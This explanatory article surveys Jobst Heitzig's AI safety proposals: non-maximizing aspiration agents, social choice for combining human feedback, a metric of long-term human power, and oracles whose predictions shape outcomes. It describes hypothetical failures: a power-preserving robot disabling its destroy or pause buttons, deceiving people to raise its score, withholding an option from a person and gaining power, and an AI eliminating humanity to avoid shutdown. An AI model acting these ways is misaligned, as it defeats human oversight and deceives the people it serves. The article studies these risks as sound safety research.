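Dima and colleagues suggest using all these criteria to make safer actions more likely while still choosing partly at random. If the criteria were instead combined into one safety score and the safest action were always taken, that score would become a new objective function, which could leave out something important like any other. Choosing partly at random is consistent with the rest of the approach, but it means that a risky action could still be chosen.

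### Objections from the forums

Several readers challenged the approach in forum discussions. One argued that the idea of an agent that maximizes nothing is incoherent. According to a classic theorem in decision theory, anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency requirements behaves as if they were maximizing some function. One of these requirements rules out trading in a circle and ending up poorer.

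Heitzig replied that one can find such a function for any behaviour after the fact by giving 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. The danger comes from agents that are given a function first and then search for its maximum. This is a good answer because Goodhart's law is about the search, and a function made up afterwards does not push the agent towards anything. However, the answer does not show that an agent without such a search is safe.

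Another reader thought that the real problem was conflicting goals. An AI that wants a few trillion paperclips, and no more, might still get rid of humanity to avoid being shut down. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, but not that they are the only one. People's goals conflict with each other, so no AI system can share the goals of everyone it affects. Heitzig thought that an AI system should refuse a task like the paperclip order because it would probably interfere with what other people want, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. The aspiration algorithm does not provide this safeguard.

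The same reader pointed out that power is useful for almost any goal, including limited ones. Heitzig accepted this, but had not seen a formal argument that non-maximizing agents would seek power just as often as maximizers. The researcher Alex Turner had argued that satisficers tend to seek power too. In Heitzig's reading, Turner assumed an agent that picks at random from all the plans that are good enough, whereas SatisfIA's agents would use safety criteria, including measures of their own power. Whether they would avoid seeking power therefore depends largely on those criteria, which the team was still developing in 2024.

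### Combining conflicting human feedback

The other half of the group's research plan addressed whose goals an AI system should follow when people's goals conflict, and it drew on Heitzig's work on voting. Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide the training. When people disagree, this process combines their preferences, even if no one has considered how.

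In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to make this choice deliberately. They wrote that the theory can help answer which people should give feedback, what kind of feedback they should give, and how to combine it. The same questions arise when developers train a model on a written set of principles, because someone has to turn many people's views into one document.

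A standard example from the theory shows why the method of combining preferences matters. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst: the first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so any scores that a program learns from these people must conflict with at least one of them.

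In spring 2024, Heitzig's group was working to build voting methods directly into the training process. Heitzig also helped organize the research community behind the workshops on social choice for AI. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues wrote that little work connected computational social choice with modern AI systems. By 2026 there was enough for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, whose topics include proofs that some training methods violate basic requirements for combining preferences fairly.

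### SatisfIA since 2024

It is unclear whether SatisfIA is still active in 2026. The latest post in its LessWrong series dates from July 2024, and Dima and colleagues released a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025. Decisions based on aspirations are still among the topics of Heitzig's working group at PIK, but he has since recruited volunteers at AI Safety Camp for a different project, on making AI safe by having it empower people.

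## The proposal that AI should preserve human power

SatisfIA's agents depend on someone to give them a goal. In August 2025, Heitzig and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, proposed an AI system that tries to keep people able to attain many possible goals, without needing to know what anyone wants. Unlike SatisfIA's agents, it maximizes a metric, although only "softly". They first described it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and reformulated the mathematics in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

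In many other designs, the AI system tries to work out people's goals. In an "assistance game", for example, it starts out unsure what a person wants and learns this from their behaviour. Heitzig and Potham avoid this approach because goals change and behaviour does not reveal them reliably. Someone who walks into the kitchen may want to make tea, get a snack or leave by the back door. Heitzig and Potham's system, which they call the robot, would try to keep all three possible. It still needs a world model, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how people would pursue each one.

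### How much power one person has

The metric starts with a single goal, such as being in the library. A person's capability to attain this goal is 1 if they are already there. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. If the person is certain to reach the library in three steps and the factor is 0.99, the capability is 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.97. If the library is closed half the time, the capability is about 0.49. Capability is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced a little for every step of delay.

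The next formula combines the capabilities C for all possible goals into the person's power I, measured in bits:

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ C<sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The table leaves out delays:

| What the person can attain | Sum of the squared capabilities | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Any of two goals, for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
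| Any of four goals, with a 50 per cent chance | 1 | 0 bits |
| Any of four goals, with a 25 per cent chance | 0.25 | −2 bits |

With an exponent of 1, four goals with a 50 per cent chance each would count as much as two certain ones. A higher exponent gives reliable options more weight. The last row helps to explain why the exponent is 2. When chance alone determines which of four outcomes occurs, each with a probability of 25 per cent, the result is as far below zero as full control over the four outcomes is above it.

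The logarithm makes power additive across independent choices. A person who can choose among four homes and, independently, between two jobs has eight combinations, and log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 is the sum of 2 bits for the homes and 1 bit for the jobs. Heitzig and Potham proved that their axioms for individual power determine this formula except for the exponent and the unit. Their axioms for capability are less restrictive, so they chose the simplest formula that satisfies them.

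All goals on the list count equally, regardless of importance. As Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, this can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list contains twenty flavours of ice cream but only one entry for medical treatment, an ice cream parlour counts as adding far more power than a hospital.

### Why equality counts

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

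P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξI</sup>

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. Two people can share 4 bits in different ways, and with ξ = 1 the results are:

| Power of the two people | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 | about 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 | about −0.09 |

As in Heitzig's work on voting, the formula comes from axioms. One, the Pigou–Dalton principle from economics, requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. Another requires P to stay the same when someone with unlimited power joins the group, because the main concern is people with too little. Others require that names do not matter and that an equal delay for everyone does not change which of two situations ranks higher. The same formula follows if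 the Pigou–Dalton principle is replaced by the requirement that some losses are so bad that no gain for an equally powerful person makes up for them.

The formula limits such trades. Suppose again that ξ = 1. A person with 1 bit, a choice between two options, adds 1/2 to the sum. If they lose that choice, they add 1, so the sum rises by 1/2. A gain in power for another person who already has at least 1 bit lowers the sum by less than 1/2, however large the gain. Such a gain therefore never justifies taking away someone else's last choice.

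However, gains for two such people can justify it. If each of them goes from 1 bit to 3, the sum falls by 3/4, which outweighs the loss. One person going from 0 bits to 2 also lowers the sum by 3/4. ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last choice against gains for a million others who have 1 bit each. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, while the 2026 paper leaves it open.

Similar formulas then combine power across time and possible futures into a measure of long-term power. They score steady power higher than fluctuating power, and reliable power higher than uncertain power.

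### What "softly" means

The robot prefers actions that lead to more long-term power, but it does not always take the best one. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2<sup>βQ</sup>, where Q is the long-term power that the action leads to, in bits, and β is the degree of maximization. If one of two actions is better by 1 bit, the robot takes it with these probabilities:

| β | Probability of the better action |
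|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 97 per cent |
| no limit | 100 per cent |

Heitzig and Potham limit β because the world model may be wrong and the metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A robot that always took the top-scoring action could badly damage those aspects. In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig said an agent that fully maximized the metric would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power.

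A low β has a drawback too, because the robot then more often takes actions that it expects to reduce people's power. In an example from the 2025 paper, some switches destroy the world, and a robot with any finite β has some chance of pressing one.

The proposal departs from Heitzig's earlier position. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, last updated in April 2024, Heitzig listed six laws for AI agents, the first of which was never to optimize with regard to any metric. Heitzig defined optimizing as trying to find an exact or approximate maximum or minimum of a given function, and in the comments counted "quantilizers", agents that choose at random among high-scoring options, as optimizers because they maximize a modified function. By that standard the robot is also an optimizer, because its probabilities maximize a mix of expected power and randomness.

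Neither paper discusses the earlier rule, but the 2026 paper mentions an alternative closer to SatisfIA's aspirations. The robot could pursue some other task provided that long-term human power does not fall, though this constraint may be impossible to meet.

### How the robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham worked out what the robot would do in several simple situations. In one of them, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong reply 10 per cent of the time. The robot can act on the first order or ask for confirmation one or more times. If the replies conflict, it starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability to get what they want is:

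| Confirmations after the first order | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks once. Without confirmation, one mistake is enough to cause the wrong action, but with one confirmation it takes two mistakes in a row. A second confirmation would prevent a few more errors but cost more in delay. (The 2025 paper arrived at two confirmations, with a formula that left out the delay in the final, successful round.)

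The robot also limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. With the exponent ζ set to 2, the best menu in the model is still so long that the person picks the wrong item almost half the time. A higher exponent leads to shorter menus.

Where possible, the robot makes binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say. A person facing two unlabelled buttons can only guess what each one does, so the labels increase the person's power. In this way, a robot could follow instructions without knowing anyone's goals.

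The least reassuring result is that the robot may disable the button that destroys it. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can decide whether to use it, and a working destroy button adds another. A pause is reversible, but destruction ends the robot's help forever. If the robot maximizes fully and its discount factor is 0.99, it usually leaves the pause button on and disables the destroy button. It leaves the destroy button on only if it expects the person almost never to press it.

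The robot disables the pause button too if it expects the person to press it more than about one time in eleven. This limit depends on how useful the robot thinks it is. If its help added 50 bits instead of 10, the limit would fall to roughly one time in fifty. A robot that overrates its usefulness would therefore be harder to pause, even though faulty judgement is one of the main reasons to pause it.

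In another example from the 2025 paper, a person could use a pill to enter a permanent coma. If the person could otherwise attain about 100 goals, the robot would hand over the pill only if the chance that they would take it was below about one in a million at each step. The rule prevents irreversible harm, but it also lets the robot withhold the pill from a person who may have good reasons for wanting it.

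### The gridworld experiment

The 2025 paper tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated map of square cells. A simulated human wanted to reach a green square, but a locked door blocked the way and only the robot could open it. The robot did not know about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the human would move towards each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended only on the human's power. The robot received no reward for picking up the key, opening the door or getting the human to the green square. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 and ξ to 1, and raised β to 5 during training.

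They ran the training five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside so the human could pass. Each step made sense because opening the door let the human reach more cells.

The experiment shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour without a specified task, at least on a small map. It involved only one human, so it could not test how the robot shares power among people. It also had no pause button or opportunity for deception. The 2026 paper has no experiment and leaves practical tests to a companion paper.

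### Manipulation and other drawbacks

Heitzig and Potham point out several ways in which the robot might behave badly. It might deceive people if false beliefs made them more powerful. In their example, two people each decide whether to cooperate, and their chances of attaining their goals depend on both decisions:

| What they do | Chances of attaining their goals |
|---|---|
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 each |
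| One cooperates | 1/3 for the one who cooperates, 1 for the other |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |

If both know what the other will do, one cooperates and the other does not. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will refuse, each prefers to cooperate, because a chance of 1/3 is better than 1/6. Both then end up with a chance of 3/4. This raises the metric, so the robot has a reason to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

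The robot might also gain more power than the people it helps. If it does research and shares the results, it may be the only one that understands some of them. It might resist being paused or destroyed, or redistribute power between people. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that all of these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured by the metric. This defence is weak if the metric is incomplete, and they themselves limit β because it might be.

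They also expect difficulties with population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. For example, if a third person with 2 bits joins two others with 2 bits each, P falls from 1 to about 0.42, although nobody has lost anything.

Most importantly, Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach, in which outsiders try to make it fail. They are especially concerned that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model, which would lead the robot to engage in "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

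### Can language models build the world model?

Writing a world model by hand for every new situation is impractical, so Heitzig and four co-authors tested whether language models could do it in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal et al., 2026). They wrote 44 scenarios. Ten were simple cases for checking the evaluation itself, and the rest were 9 games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations and 14 scenarios that depended on cultural norms. Five language models turned these descriptions into 410 world models.

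In the games, 134 of 135 world models were mechanically valid, meaning that the program could run them and that, for example, their probabilities added up to 1. But only 28 exactly matched the reference model that the researchers had written. For the rest, the researchers measured the similarity with a score called F1, which combines two numbers. Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports. The formula is

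F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

A perfect match scores 1. With a coverage of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2, F1 is 0.32, well below the ordinary average of 0.5, so a model cannot make up for a lot of invented material by including everything it should. The mean F1 in the games was 0.366:

| Language model | Mean coverage | Mean precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
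| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

All five language models had lower precision than coverage, so they tended to add things that were not in the reference. In a bidding game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 produced four, although the instructions ruled out invented bids. In the open-ended situations, four of the five models mostly left things out instead.

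Errors like these could mislead the robot. If a world model contains two exits that do not exist, a person with two real options appears to have four, or 2 bits of power instead of 1, so the robot may see no need to help. Most of the language models also produced world models with a different structure when the researchers added or removed the name of the country in a scenario.

A low F1 does not always mean that a world model is wrong, because there can be several reasonable ways to describe a situation. Djaffal and colleagues think this is probably why the mean score varied more between games, from 0.10 to 0.63, than between language models. They showed that a working world model may be inaccurate, but they did not measure how the inaccuracies would affect human power or the robot's decisions.

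### Predictions that change the outcome

A world model must also handle predictions that influence what they predict. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) studied this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. An answer of 10 per cent may prove correct because it scares them off, while 90 per cent may prove correct because it attracts enough money and effort. Accuracy alone does not determine which answer to give, so an oracle could learn to choose the one whose consequences it prefers.

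Heitzig removes this choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. People could adopt any narrower answer within the set, including no answer at all, and each would result in some probability of success. The rule requires these probabilities together to make up exactly the reported set. The possible sets, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice, the kind of structure that Heitzig had counted in the early mathematical work. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest set that meets the rule's requirement, and the oracle reports it.

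Suppose the startup has a 40 per cent chance without any forecast. A forecast of 40 per cent would lower the chance to about 31 per cent, and further updates would bring it down towards 10. If the oracle may only report ranges, and people react to a range no more strongly than to the individual values in it, the answer is 10 to 40 per cent. This range excludes 90 per cent because repeated updates from 40 would never reach it. Another version of the rule requires the set to contain every self-fulfilling answer, which gives 10 to 90 per cent in Heitzig's worked example. Heitzig leaves open which version is better and how an oracle could learn what would have happened if it had given other answers.
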